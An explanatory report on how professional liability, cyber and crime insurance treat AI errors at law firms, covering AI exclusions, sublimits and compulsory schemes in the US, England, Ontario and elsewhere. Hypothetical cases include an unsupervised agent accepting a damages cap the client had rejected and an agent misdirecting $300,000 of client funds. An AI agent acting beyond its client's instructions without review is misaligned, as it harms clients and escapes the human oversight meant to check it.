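Passannante (2023), in *Insurance Coverage For ChatGPT Legal Fiasco*, imagines a lawyer who reports a claim over invented citations to both insurers. The cyber insurer calls it a malpractice claim, and the malpractice insurer calls it a cyber claim. Insurers could have that dispute even more easily over a leak of client data, which looks like both kinds of claim. The malpractice form also pays only after any other valid insurance has paid. If the cyber policy has a similar clause, each insurer can say that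 the other must pay first. Snape (2026), in *AI sharpens attacks on law firms*, reports that underwriting specialists at Amwins have flagged small sublimits and uncertain cover as key issues for agents who sell insurance to law firms.

### An agent sends something nobody approved

Suppose the firm has switched off the approval setting on its agent. While negotiating a contract, the agent emails the other side and accepts a limit on damages that the client had rejected. The other side signs, and the client later loses $1 million because of the limit.

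Negotiating a contract is still legal work for a client, but it's less clear who committed the wrongful act. The form covers an act by the firm, its lawyers and employees, or "a person for whom you are legally liable". An AI agent is not a person, so the firm's best argument is that the error was its own, because it let the agent send emails without review. That should be enough in most cases, since failing to supervise work is a familiar kind of mistake.

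A firm may offer clients or the public an AI tool that works without a lawyer's oversight, such as a chatbot on its website. Bassingthwaighte gives two reasons an insurer could refuse to cover the tool's errors. The insurer could say that no lawyer provided a service, or that the firm had allowed the unauthorised practice of law, which malpractice policies typically exclude, although the form used here does not. Both reasons are weaker when the firm's own lawyers are handling the matter and the agent does one part of it.

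Payments are a bigger problem. Suppose the agent misreads an invoice and sends $300,000 from the client account to the wrong company, which then goes bankrupt. The form excludes claims based on the "intentional or unintentional conversion" of client funds. Conversion means dealing with someone else's property as if one had the right to, and an honest mistake can qualify. The insurer would probably refuse to pay, even if the firm had chosen and tested the agent carefully.

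Coverage is not much better if a fraudster tricked the agent with a fake invoice. The form covers up to $25,000 for losses from fraudulent payment instructions, and only if someone first tried to verify the instruction by phone, using a number from an independent source. An agent that pays based on an email alone does not meet that condition.

Crime insurance typically covers theft by employees and some kinds of fraud by outsiders, and an AI agent's misreading of a genuine invoice is neither. Above the Law's *Your Cyber Insurance May Not Be Ready For Autonomous AI* asks whether an inappropriate transaction by an agent is a cyber incident, a professional liability issue or an operational failure. The firm's malpractice, cyber and crime insurers could all have a plausible reason to refuse a claim for the misread invoice.

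### A sanction, and a client who wants the fees back

In the last case, a judge fines the firm $5,000 for citing invented cases and orders it to pay $40,000 of the other side's legal fees. The client demands a refund of the $60,000 it paid for the work.

The firm pays the fine itself, as it would under the New York form. Another insurer's form also excludes sanctions (ePerils, 2016). The $40,000 looks more like ordinary compensation, but courts may treat it as a sanction too. In *Wesco Insurance Company v. Roderick Linton Belfance, LLP*, a federal appeals court considered an Ohio firm whose lawyers had to pay fees to school districts after bringing abusive cases. Murphy (2022) asked whether the average attorney would call such an award a "sanction". The court decided that lawyers routinely do, and that the insurer owed neither a defence nor payment (Claims Journal, 2022). The form here is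 even more explicit, as it names awards under Rule 11 and 28 U.S.C. §1927, two of the main federal rules that judges use to make lawyers pay for abusive litigation.

A malpractice policy may not cover an amount even if a court calls it "damages." In June 2026, a Michigan appeals court ordered a lawyer who had cited invented precedent to pay actual damages and expenses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney's AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026). Because the court imposed them as a sanction, a policy that excludes sanctions probably would not cover them. But Lowenstein Sandler notes that some policies have definitions broad enough to include money owed to a court or to opposing counsel.

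The firm must also refund the $60,000 itself. OBLIC, the bar-related insurer in Ohio, tells its lawyers that they have no cover when a client sues to get fees back. If the client sues over both the fees and a lost case, the insurer generally has to defend the whole lawsuit, though the firm would still pay any refund. Passannante describes this duty to defend as a near-universal rule for partly covered claims. The form also reimburses up to $25,000 of the lawyer's defence costs, with no retention, if the bar opens a disciplinary case.

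The most expensive uncertainty is whether the policy covers a client's loss from a court sanction. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that a federal court in New York entered a default judgment as a sanction in a case with invented citations. A client who loses a $1 million case that way has an obvious malpractice claim. But the form excludes sanctions and "any amounts that are a consequence of" them, and the insurer could argue that the client's whole loss is such a consequence. The firm could answer that the clause applies to penalties on lawyers, not losses to clients. Courts tend to read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer, as Crawford points out, so the firm might well win. Until a court decides, a firm can't be sure that its policy covers such a loss.

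### Can the insurer recover the money from the AI vendor?

Under subrogation, an insurer that pays a claim takes over the firm's right to recover the loss from anyone else who caused it. In the case of the missed clause, the insurer could pursue the company that sold the agent.

The insurer can use only the rights that the firm has against the vendor, and the firm may have signed most of them away. Suppose the firm pays $40,000 a year for the agent, and its contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, as software contracts often do. The insurer has paid $550,000 and can recover at most $40,000. Under the Attorneys Advantage form, that money goes first to the cost of recovering it. The firm's $50,000 retention comes last, so the firm would get none of it back.

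The vendor can also blame the lawyer. Testudo, the agency that tracks AI incidents, says vendors pass liability to the firms that use their tools. Insurance Insider US explains that a firm takes on the liability when it reviews the output before anyone outside the firm sees it. The lawyer's review makes the malpractice claim easier to insure, but it also makes it harder to win a claim against the vendor.

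Vendors are more exposed when no lawyer was involved. Nippon Life, an insurer, is suing OpenAI over a woman who settled a disability claim in January 2024 and about a year later asked ChatGPT to help her reopen it. Nippon says it spent $300,000 responding to the filings that followed, and it accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, according to Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*. When a law firm's agent works without review, the vendor's exposure is somewhere in between. No lawyer checked the email before it went out, but the vendor can point out that the firm chose to switch off the approval setting.

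A few vendors offer to take on some of the loss. Orbital Witness, a London company whose AI checks property documents, worked with First Title Insurance on a guarantee that pays if the AI makes a mistake in a residential purchase. The guarantee cost a few dollars per policy and had produced no claims when ABA Journal reported on it in early 2025.

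## What do AI exclusions say, and how common are they in law firms' policies?

The broadest AI exclusions could remove cover for almost any work that a lawyer did with AI's help, even when a person made the mistake. Most malpractice policies still seem to lack such exclusions. Brokers have started to see them in law firms' policies, but nobody has published a count, and many of the exclusions in the news are in other kinds of insurance.

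### Hamilton's clause

The insurer Hamilton introduced AI exclusions in its professional liability forms as early as 2024, according to Insurance Insider US. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* reports that Hamilton has refused cover for anything "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" a generative AI tool. Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook Episode 53* (2026) quotes a clause with the same phrase from an actual policy but does not name the insurer.

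The clause that Haynes Boone quotes excludes "defense costs" as well as damages, so the insurer would not pay for a lawyer to defend the firm. It also applies to "any actual or alleged use" of generative AI, so the firm could lose its cover just because a client wrongly accuses it of letting a chatbot write the client's contract. But the clause applies only to use by the insured, so the firm should still be covered if it overlooks an AI error in someone else's document.

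Hamilton's definition of generative AI covers systems that produce text, images, audio or synthetic data in response to a user's prompts. It lists ChatGPT, Midjourney, DALL-E and Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in 2024, only as examples, so newer tools count too. An agent that drafts changes to a contract and emails them clearly fits. A firm might argue that an agent that only makes payments produces no text or images, but the insurer would point out that most agents run on a language model.

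### How much AI does it take?

Suppose a lawyer at the invented firm asks an AI research tool for cases about late deliveries, and it returns five real ones. She reads them and writes the brief herself. The client loses a case worth $400,000 and sues the firm. Whether an exclusion applies depends on its wording and on what went wrong:

- The tool missed the leading case, and so did she. The AI search helped to cause the loss, so a clause with the words "arising out of" probably applies. As Crawford explains, courts read those words to require only a causal connection, not direct causation. It would not help the firm that she should have searched further.
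- The tool found the leading case, but she misread it. The insurer could argue that the claim arose out of a brief built on AI research. The firm could answer that she would have misread the case wherever she had found it. Policyholder Pulse notes that courts have found cover where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct.
- The brief was good, but she filed it a day late. The search did not cause the delay, so the firm should win if the clause only says "arising out of". If it also says "in any way involving", the insurer can point out that the claim is about a brief and that the brief involved AI.

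Haynes Boone considers the last kind of claim, in which somebody used AI to produce the work but the complaint has nothing to do with AI. The firm's answer to whether such a claim would still "in any way involve" AI is "Maybe." It advises policyholders to have the whole phrase replaced with "for". The exclusion would then apply only to a claim for the negligent use of AI. Of the three briefs, only the one that missed the leading case would then lead to a claim at serious risk of being excluded.

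Crawford gives an even more trivial example, in which an email program's AI suggests a reply with a crucial typo and somebody sends it without noticing. Malpractice insurers have presumably always paid for some email typos, but under a broad exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay because software wrote this one.

As of July 2026, no leading case had tested an AI exclusion, according to Alana McMullin, a partner at the law firm Lathrop GPM, in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A firm can't rely on a court to read an exclusion narrowly. For example, a California appeals court denied the company Practice Fusion more than $118 million of directors' and officers' cover because of a broad exclusion for professional services, according to the blog Policyholder Pulse. The blog, which takes the policyholder's side, argues that the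 court applied the exclusion too widely.

### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

Berkley, another insurer, has a longer exclusion that it calls "absolute". It applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", while the clause that Haynes Boone quotes applies only to use by the insured. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces Berkley's exclusion, several parts of which would matter a great deal in a malpractice policy.

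One part of the exclusion covers claims over a failure to notice content that a third party made with AI. Suppose an expert witness uses a chatbot to write a report, the chatbot invents a medical study, and the firm files the report without checking it. The exclusion would apply even though nobody at the firm used AI. Another part covers inadequate AI policies or training, which a client would probably allege if a junior lawyer misused a chatbot. The exclusion also covers any product or service the firm uses that incorporates AI, as many word processors, email programs and legal databases now do. Finally, it covers promises that a chatbot makes, which would presumably include the engagement letter that an agent sends by itself in the Oregon State Bar's example.

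Berkley's definition of AI is wider than Hamilton's. It covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system doesn't have to write anything. A spam filter that hides a court notice would probably qualify, and so would software that ranks documents by relevance in a lawsuit, which litigators used long before ChatGPT. *AI Exclusions* (Harrington, 2026) replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "computers" in Berkley's clause to show how little a policy would cover if it excluded losses from computers.

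Other insurers have also had trouble defining AI. The Insurer's *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (2025) found that Frederick Mutual had defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". In a filing it later withdrew, Philadelphia Insurance defined generative AI as the content an AI tool produces, not the tool itself. Vague definitions are also a problem for insurers, because courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in the policyholder's favour.

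Berkley's clause may not be a malpractice exclusion. National Law Review and Insurance Journal both report that Berkley intends it for errors and omissions insurance, which includes malpractice. But the published form, PC 51380, amends the directors' and officers', employment and fiduciary parts of a policy. Those parts cover claims about how people run a business, such as a job applicant's complaint about a biased hiring tool. The wording fits that purpose, since it refers to "the Company's business or operations" and to what the company discloses about AI. Berkley may use similar wording for professionals, but no version for lawyers seems to be public.

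### The general liability forms

The most widely reported exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy forms. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. They define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Verisk drew on definitions from government sources and the association of state insurance regulators.

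| Wording | Insurance it amends | Claims it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | Professional liability | Claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI |
| Berkley PC 51380 | Directors' and officers', employment and fiduciary liability | Claims "attributable to" anyone's use of AI, among others |
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
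| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |

A law firm's general liability policy pays if a visitor slips on the office stairs. It normally doesn't pay for bad legal advice, so none of the ISO forms would remove cover for an invented citation or a missed clause. But if a chatbot writes a post for the firm's website that defames a competitor, the claim is for personal and advertising injury, which CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would exclude.

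### Sublimits

An insurer that doesn't want to exclude AI altogether can use a sublimit to cap what it pays for AI claims. Insurance Insider US reported in May 2026 that some errors and omissions insurers had started to do this. It describes sublimits as a form of affirmative cover, because a policy with an AI sublimit expressly insures some AI losses.

A sublimit usually reduces cover for a firm whose policy previously did not mention AI. Suppose the invented firm's insurer adds a $250,000 sublimit for AI claims, and the clause the agent missed costs a client $600,000. Leaving out defence costs, the insurer pays $250,000 and the firm pays $350,000. Under the old policy, the firm would have paid only its $50,000 retention, and under a full exclusion it would pay the whole $600,000. If defence costs count towards the sublimit, a long lawsuit could use up most of the $250,000 before the client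 receives anything.

A sublimit can lead to the same dispute over causation as an exclusion. In the case of the brief the lawyer filed a day late, the insurer would want to treat the loss as an AI claim, while the firm would want to treat it as a missed deadline.

### How common are AI exclusions in lawyers' policies?

People who sell or write malpractice insurance mostly describe AI exclusions as rare. Burke, the Jencap broker, and Bassingthwaighte of ALPS both say lawyers' policies typically do not exclude negligence claims that result from the use of generative AI. *2026 Market Trends*, a report by another broker, Brown & Brown, discusses AI errors in court filings and describes the market for law firms as generally stable. It mentions rising defence costs and insurers that want higher retentions, but not AI exclusions.

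The main evidence that AI exclusions are appearing in lawyers' policies comes from brokers who spoke to Insurance Insider US in May 2026, some of whom had seen sweeping exclusions and expected more. According to the same article, exclusions weren't widespread, and most errors and omissions policies still didn't mention AI. Maschke, Nelson and Simek, in *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*, warn lawyers that exclusions are appearing in errors and omissions policies, but the wording they quote is Berkley's.

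The broker Willis has reported a much bigger change, according to Recamara's *AI adoption is outpacing governance frameworks, Willis warns*. It described a "structural break" in professional liability between January 2025 and January 2026, with insurers moving from silent cover to absolute exclusions or explicit warranties, which are promises by the policyholder on which the cover depends. Recamara gives no figures for this. Other accounts of Willis's work are hard to reconcile with this report. In Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026), Willis researchers warn that AI exposure is building in professional indemnity and other lines, often under policies that don't mention AI. In July, panellists on a Willis webcast said explicit AI exclusions were still rare in directors' and officers' insurance, according to Intelligent Insurer's *D&O market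 holds off on AI exclusions, but silent coverage gaps loom* (2026). Berkley wrote its form for that line, among others.

Most lawyers' policies therefore probably still did not mention AI in mid-2026, while an unknown minority had an AI exclusion or sublimit. This estimate is based on the impressions of brokers and insurers, not on a count of policies. A broker sees only its own clients' policies and may remember unusual clauses better than ordinary ones. Policies normally renew once a year, so these proportions could have changed since.

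### What state filings can show

Insurers usually have to file new policy wording with state regulators, so filings could in principle provide a better measure of how common AI exclusions are. Insuraviews, a company that collects these filings, analysed more than 40,000 forms filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026. About 15,000 were exclusions of all kinds. Only 342 of those were for professional liability, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

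The number that concerned AI must have been lower. Insuraviews also counted 146 professional liability and errors and omissions exclusions for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. If the two counts use the same categories, fewer than 200 filings are left for AI and all other subjects, across all professions and states. Nobody seems to have published a figure for lawyers alone.

A filed form may never appear in a policy. Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents, calls it a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer can use on some clients and not others. The filings also don't cover the whole market, because surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that ordinary licensed insurers decline, generally do not have to file their wording. Some of them already use AI exclusions.

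PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report by The Information that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI damages from general liability policies. Because the figure covers general liability, it is very weak evidence about law firms' malpractice cover. Insuraviews found that regulators had approved just over 41% of AI exclusions and rejected under 1%. The rest were presumably still pending or had not needed a formal decision. Regulators' reasons for rejecting exclusions included overly broad wording and poor definitions of generative AI.

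Large firms also need to check more than one policy. About 40% of the AI exclusions that Insuraviews found were for umbrella and excess insurance, which pays once the policy below it runs out. Those exclusions were written for commercial policies in general, but a malpractice insurer could add a similar one. Suppose the invented firm buys a second policy that adds $5 million of coverage above its first, and only the second has an AI exclusion. An AI error costs a client $8 million. The first insurer pays its $5 million and the second pays nothing, so the firm owes $3 million. Without the exclusion, it would have owed $50,000.

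### Why insurers want exclusions

Insurers' main worry is that they can't yet price the risk. Lyons describes a faulty AI system on a production line that passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices, where a human inspector might have missed one. Insurers have little past data to estimate how often that will happen. In legal work, a research tool could give hundreds of firms the same outdated rule, and an insurer covering many of those firms would face all their claims at once.

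AIG similarly told Illinois regulators that generative AI is a broad technology and that claims would probably increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". For a law firm, a policy with an AI exclusion may well be better than no policy, but few firms have to make that choice because most malpractice insurers still offer silent cover.

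Competition is probably the main reason exclusions have stayed rare. Garczynski, the EPIC broker, told Snape in June 2026 that insurers had abundant capacity for lawyers' professional liability, so a firm that dislikes a new clause can often find another insurer. A source at a large broker told Insurance Insider US that insurers also don't want to damage long client relationships by adding a broad exclusion before they know what they want to exclude.

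Some predictions that insurers would quickly adopt AI exclusions look premature. A co-founder of Testudo, which stands to gain business from exclusions, predicted that 95% of insurers would "immediately employ" the ISO exclusions. In July 2026, Lam did not know how many insurers had adopted them.

### The cyber precedent

Insurers often compare AI exclusions with the cyber exclusions that ended "silent cyber". That change was slow and is still going on. Big "I" reports that insurers were still filing new cyber exclusions for other kinds of policy in 2026, and some offered to sell the cover back. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* cites an older example, when insurers tried to exclude the growing risk of pollution from ordinary policies. Maschke and colleagues think AI exclusions are appearing faster than cyber exclusions did, and with less precise wording.

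If AI follows the same path, insurers may exclude it first and later sell back some of the cover. Chubb was among the insurers that asked to exclude AI from general liability policies. *Chubb CEO Greenberg* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Evan Greenberg, said in October 2026 that the industry could apply the approach it had used for earlier emerging risks. The Insuraviews presenters expect AI exclusions to split into two types, as cyber exclusions did. One type would exclude all AI, and the other would restore cover for AI use that the policyholder discloses and can audit.

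The comparison is weaker for malpractice insurance. A hacker's break-in is usually separate from the firm's legal advice, so different policies can cover the two losses. When a lawyer uses AI to research and draft a contract, the AI's part is much harder to separate from the lawyer's. The firm's cyber policy also would not normally pay for a bad clause. If malpractice insurers excluded AI before anyone offered affordable cover for such errors, firms would bear the losses themselves.

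### What firms can say in reply

If an insurer relies on a broad AI exclusion, the firm can argue that the exclusion makes its cover illusory. Policyholder Pulse explains that courts have often refused to read an exclusion so widely that it "swallows" the cover the policy promised. The argument should become stronger as lawyers use AI for more of their work. But an insurer could answer that the policy still covers conflicts of interest, missed deadlines and everything lawyers do without AI. For now, that answer would probably defeat the argument at many firms, at least if the insurer applies the exclusion only to errors that AI helped to cause.

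The insurer's duty to defend partly covered lawsuits may be more useful in practice. If a client sues over both a missed deadline and a brief that AI researched badly, the insurer might therefore have to defend the firm against the whole lawsuit. The client's lawyer also has a reason to leave AI out of the complaint, because an insurer is often the easiest source of settlement money.

Policyholder Pulse also suggests looking at older policies without an AI exclusion. This approach works best for general liability policies that cover injuries during the policy year, even if the claim comes later. An older claims-made malpractice policy helps only if the firm reported the claim or the mistake in time.

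Negotiating before renewal is safer than relying on any of these arguments. Besides narrowing "arising out of", Jones Day suggests asking for exceptions for incidental AI use and for negligence. An exception for incidental use would protect the lawyer whose email program suggested a typo, though the parties could still disagree about what counts as incidental. An exception for negligence would restore almost all of the policy's coverage, since most malpractice claims allege negligence. An insurer that wanted the exclusion would therefore be unlikely to agree to it. Firms may have less need to negotiate where regulators set minimum policy terms that do not allow the exclusion.

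## What can insurers do where regulators fix the policy terms?

In England and Wales, an insurer may not exclude AI errors from the cover that every regulated law firm must buy. It can still turn a firm away, charge it more, make it pay more of each loss, or exclude AI from cover above the compulsory limit. Ontario's insurer, LAWPRO, can't turn lawyers away. In most American states, insurers have far more freedom over exclusions, and a firm can practise without insurance.

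### The minimum terms in England and Wales

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) requires the firms it authorises to buy a policy that meets its minimum terms. Incorporated firms need at least £3 million of cover for each claim, while sole practitioners and ordinary partnerships need at least £2 million. The insurer must pay defence costs on top of these amounts. It can't cap the total it pays in a year, and it can't refuse a claim because the mistake happened before a certain date.

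An insurer may use only the exclusions on a closed list. They cover:

- claims that an earlier policy already covers
- injury and property damage, unless bad legal work caused it
- partnership and employment disputes
- the firm's debts and some of its commercial contracts
- fines and penalties
- the liability of anyone who acted dishonestly, though not of innocent colleagues
- some liabilities of directors and officers
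- war, terrorism and asbestos, again with an exception for legal work
- payments that would breach international sanctions
- some cyber and data protection losses.

These terms would change the result in one of the worst American cases, in which an agent misreads an invoice and sends a client's money to the wrong company. The SRA's list doesn't include the American form's exclusion for conversion of client funds, and the compulsory cover includes a firm's duty to put right a breach of the rules on client money. An English insurer would probably have to pay, and only someone who had been dishonest would lose cover. The insurer also couldn't require the firm to claim on its cyber policy first.

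English policies may also pay some costs that American forms treat as sanctions. The exclusion for fines and penalties extends to the costs of professional conduct complaints, but it doesn't mention orders to pay an opponent's costs in ordinary litigation. Frank Maher, a partner at Keystone Law, told Shahid for a Law Gazette article that such orders in hallucination cases are the main AI exposure he has seen.

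### Could an insurer add an AI exclusion?

An insurer could not lawfully exclude AI from the compulsory layer, because AI is not on the list of permitted exclusions. A sublimit such as $250,000 would not be allowed either, because the insurer may not set any monetary limit below the required one. The insurer also could not make cover depend on a lawyer reviewing all AI output, because it can't refuse a claim over a breach of a policy condition.

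If an insurer added the exclusion anyway, the minimum terms would override it. The SRA's *Participating Insurer's Agreement 2025* (2025), which insurers must sign before they can sell this cover, requires them to amend any policy that conflicts with the minimum terms, and the firm can enforce that obligation itself.

The cyber exclusion comes closest to an AI exclusion, because it mentions a "partial or total failure of any computer system", which an insurer might say includes an agent's mistake. The exclusion leaves cover for the firm's civil liability to clients in place, so it mostly affects the firm's own losses, such as the cost of rebuilding files that the agent deleted. The SRA's *The professional indemnity insurance market for law firms* confirms that every compulsory policy must cover third parties' losses from a cyber-attack.

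*The implications of Artificial Intelligence on your Professional Indemnity Insurance*, by the broker PIB Insurance, warns that a firm might have no cover for legal work that an AI system does entirely by itself, because policies typically refer to services by a person or a solicitor. This looks doubtful for the compulsory layer. The minimum terms insure the firm itself against liability arising from "private legal practice", and PIB doesn't identify a clause that requires a human to have done the work. An insurer could still dispute whether a particular AI product was part of the firm's legal practice.

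Above the compulsory limit, insurers are free to exclude AI. Howden's *1 April 2026 solicitors’ PII renewal review* (2026) warns that these excess policies don't have to follow the minimum terms and that their wording varies a lot. Suppose an incorporated English firm buys £10 million of cover, of which the top £7 million has an AI exclusion. If an AI error costs a client £5 million, the firm has to find £2 million itself, plus its share of the first layer. (Insurers sometimes split the compulsory £3 million into layers as well, but every layer within it must meet the minimum terms.)

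Insurers could also ask for the list to change, as happened with cyber. New Law Journal's *Affirmative cyber cover* reported in October 2021 that the SRA had sent a new cyber clause for approval to the Legal Services Board, which oversees the SRA. The clause protected clients and other third parties but left out most of the firm's own losses. Maher expects insurers to seek AI exclusions in due course. If the SRA followed the cyber model, an AI exclusion would do little to reduce what insurers pay for bad legal work.

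### When a firm gives a false answer about AI

An English insurer can't rescind the compulsory cover, even if the firm lied in its application. It has to pay the client and then try to recover the money from the people responsible.

Suppose a partner tells the insurer that a lawyer approves every email the firm's agent sends, although she knows the approval setting is off. An unreviewed email then costs a client £600,000. The insurer pays, less any excess, and can then ask the partner for as much as is "just and equitable" given how much her false answer harmed its interests. If the insurer would have accepted the firm anyway for another £10,000 in premium, £10,000 may be a fair amount. If it would have refused the firm, it could reasonably ask for everything it paid. The rules don't give a formula, so both figures are guesses at what a court would decide.

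The insurer can recover only from those who knowingly or recklessly made or condoned the false statement. If the firm is a company, the insurer can't treat the firm as responsible unless every director was involved. Employees have further protection. The insurer therefore bears the risk that a partner who lied can't afford to repay it, while the client is no worse off for the lie. Honest answers matter less to clients than they do in America, but they may matter more to the partner who signs the form.

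### The levers that remain

The excess, or retention, may be the most useful tool an English insurer has left. The firm and the insurer can agree an excess of any amount and "on such terms" as they like. That seems to allow a £100,000 excess for errors by unreviewed agents and £10,000 for everything else, which would give the firm a strong reason to keep the approval setting on. But the excess can't apply to defence costs, and if the firm fails to pay its share to the client within 30 days, the insurer has to pay it on demand, so a very high excess would give the insurer little protection if the firm couldn't pay it. Howden's review of the April renewals doesn't mention any AI excess.

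Insurers can also set their own premiums using any risk factor they choose, and several now ask about AI at renewal. They can offer a separate AI policy, but they can't make a firm buy one as a condition of compulsory cover.

Refusing to insure a firm is the harshest option, because a firm that can't find cover must close. One sole practitioner who carried on without it was struck off (Hilborne, 2026, *Solicitor who practised for over a year without insurance struck off*). Refusal can also cost the insurer money, because if the firm finds no replacement, its last insurer must keep covering it while it winds down, and then cover claims made in the following six years. An insurer that drops a firm because of its AI use could therefore end up paying for AI errors the firm has already made.

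### Have insurers left the market?

In a survey published on 23 July 2024, 38% of insurers said they had considered leaving the solicitors' market entirely. The law firm Browne Jacobson ran the survey with the International Underwriting Association, which represents insurers in London. Fourteen of the 28 participating insurers responded, according to CIR Magazine's *Trouble ahead in solicitors’ PI?*, so the 38% was about five companies. The 14 covered around half of law firms' policies.

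Browne Jacobson's *Survey finds 38% of insurers considering pulling out* attributes the result to *Discovery Land v Axis* rather than to AI. That 2024 Court of Appeal decision made it harder for insurers to treat several claims as one, and insurers were paying more in the compulsory layer than they had expected. Of those surveyed, 69% said they would definitely change their underwriting strategy that year, and more than half of that group planned to raise prices. Browne Jacobson used the results to argue for looser minimum terms, and insurers that also wanted looser terms had a reason to sound worried in their answers.

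The ruling could still matter a great deal for AI. Suppose the faulty system that puts the same bad clause into 30 clients' contracts were instead at an English firm, and each client lost £400,000. Under the New York form, an insurer could treat the losses as one claim. Under the SRA's terms, it can combine similar mistakes only if they occur in "related matters or transactions", and contracts for 30 unconnected clients probably aren't related. The insurer would then owe the whole £12 million, less 30 excesses, with no yearly cap. It could argue that installing the faulty system was a single act that caused every loss, but after *Discovery Land* it would be unwise to rely on that.

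Browne Jacobson also asked insurers about wording that combines all claims with the same "originating cause", and three-quarters said it would make them keener to insure solicitors. A flaw in one AI system would easily count as an originating cause, so insurers have a new reason to press for this wording.

Insurers have not left the market so far. Two weeks after the survey, New Law Journal (2024) reported Howden's finding that three insurers had entered and none had left. By April 2026, 52 insurers were participating, the most ever and twice as many as in 2019. This shows that insurers will compete for solicitors' business without an AI exclusion while AI claims are rare. Howden knew of no significant AI-related claims at that point, so insurers have not yet had to pay an expensive one.

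Strict minimum terms may already make cover more expensive. According to Browne Jacobson, solicitors pay a median of 5% of turnover for professional indemnity insurance, compared with 2% or less for chartered accountants. It attributes the difference mainly to the minimum terms. They probably contribute, but solicitors also hold large sums for clients, and the SRA's research links holding more client money to higher premium rates.

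### Ontario's single insurer

Every Canadian lawyer in private practice must have insurance, and each province or territory has one mandatory provider (Kang, 2022, *What You Need to Know About LAWPRO*). Ontario's provider, LAWPRO, guarantees cover to every licensed lawyer (LAWPRO, 2026). It even issued a default policy, with a C$600 surcharge, to lawyers who didn't apply on time, according to LAWPRO Magazine's *Insurance Issue* (2025). A lawyer could therefore get the basic C$1 million of cover per claim without answering any questions about AI that year.

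LAWPRO charged each lawyer a base premium of C$3,250 for 2026. It adjusts the bill for the kind and amount of work, with a 50% discount for lawyers who do only criminal or immigration law and a C$100 levy on most new lawsuits. Lawyers also pay a surcharge after LAWPRO pays compensation on a claim against them. None of these charges depends on AI use. The base premium rises to C$3,550 for 2027. LAWPRO Magazine (2026) attributes the increase to more frequent and expensive claims, cyber risk and the need to keep the scheme financially sound.

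LAWPRO has other ways to encourage care, and it could adapt two of them to AI. It doubles the deductible for claims over conflicts of interest and raises it by C$10,000 for some lawsuits that courts dismiss for delay. It could also raise the deductible when a lawyer files AI output without checking it. The second way is a limit on cover, which is C$250,000 for frauds that trick a lawyer into redirecting money, but lawyers can raise this to C$1 million by following four steps. A similar rule could give full cover for agents only to lawyers who approve what the agents send.

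For now, LAWPRO relies on education. In an April 2026 presentation to Toronto lawyers, it distinguished generative AI from agents, told lawyers to use paid tools and verify the answers, and encouraged them to try AI out. The presentation didn't address whether the policy covers AI errors. Lawyers who attended could claim a C$100 credit, about 3% of the base premium, whether or not they changed how they used AI.

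A compulsory scheme can be stricter. The Law Society of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Notice from the Lawyers’ Insurance Programme* requires lawyers to meet minimum security standards to qualify for its mandatory cyber cover. These include weekly backups that lawyers store offsite and test at least once a year. An equivalent standard for agents could require a log of everything they send. But a lawyer who failed to meet it would lose cover, and some of the uninsured losses would fall on clients, whom compulsory malpractice insurance is meant to protect.

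### Oregon and Victoria

Oregon's Professional Liability Fund charges most lawyers the same basic amount whatever kind of law they practise. In Victoria, Australia, law firms must insure with a public body, the Legal Practitioners' Liability Committee, which bases premiums largely on fee income. A flat charge removes most adverse selection because everyone has to buy the same basic cover, but it also makes lawyers who check their AI output help pay for those who don't.

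Where an insurer can't charge careless firms more, the profession's regulator has to do more to constrain how firms use AI. The Oregon State Bar has already advised lawyers to approve an agent's independent actions. In England, the SRA issued a warning notice on the misuse of AI on 17 August 2026. It warned that supervisors may breach their own duties if they let false citations through because they didn't review a junior's work properly. Maher told Shahid that the notice leaves out other risks, including drafting errors and what happens if an AI tool stops working.

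### Firms that can go without

Oregon and Idaho require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance. Most states don't, although some make uninsured lawyers tell their clients. If every insurer turned down the invented firm because its agent emails people without review, the firm could usually keep practising and leave the agent running. Large corporate clients might insist on insurance, but a family buying a house might never ask. If the agent then cost a client $600,000, the client could recover only what the firm and any responsible lawyers were able to pay.

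## What do insurers ask about AI before they offer cover?

Malpractice insurers have started to ask law firms about AI, but most of their questions are general, such as whether the firm has a policy on using AI. Lawyers who advise insurers have proposed much more detailed questions. Questions about AI agents come mainly from cyber insurance, and none of the malpractice forms discussed here includes them. An insurer could therefore cover the invented firm without learning that the firm's agent sends emails no lawyer has approved.

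### What the application forms contain

English firms fill in Marsh's *2026 Solicitors Proposal Form* (2026) so that the broker can approach insurers for them. The form has 20 pages and one question about AI, 11(h): "Do you have a policy regarding AI and in particular Generative AI?" The firm ticks yes or no and adds brief details on its headed notepaper. The question doesn't cover which tools the firm uses or who checks the results.

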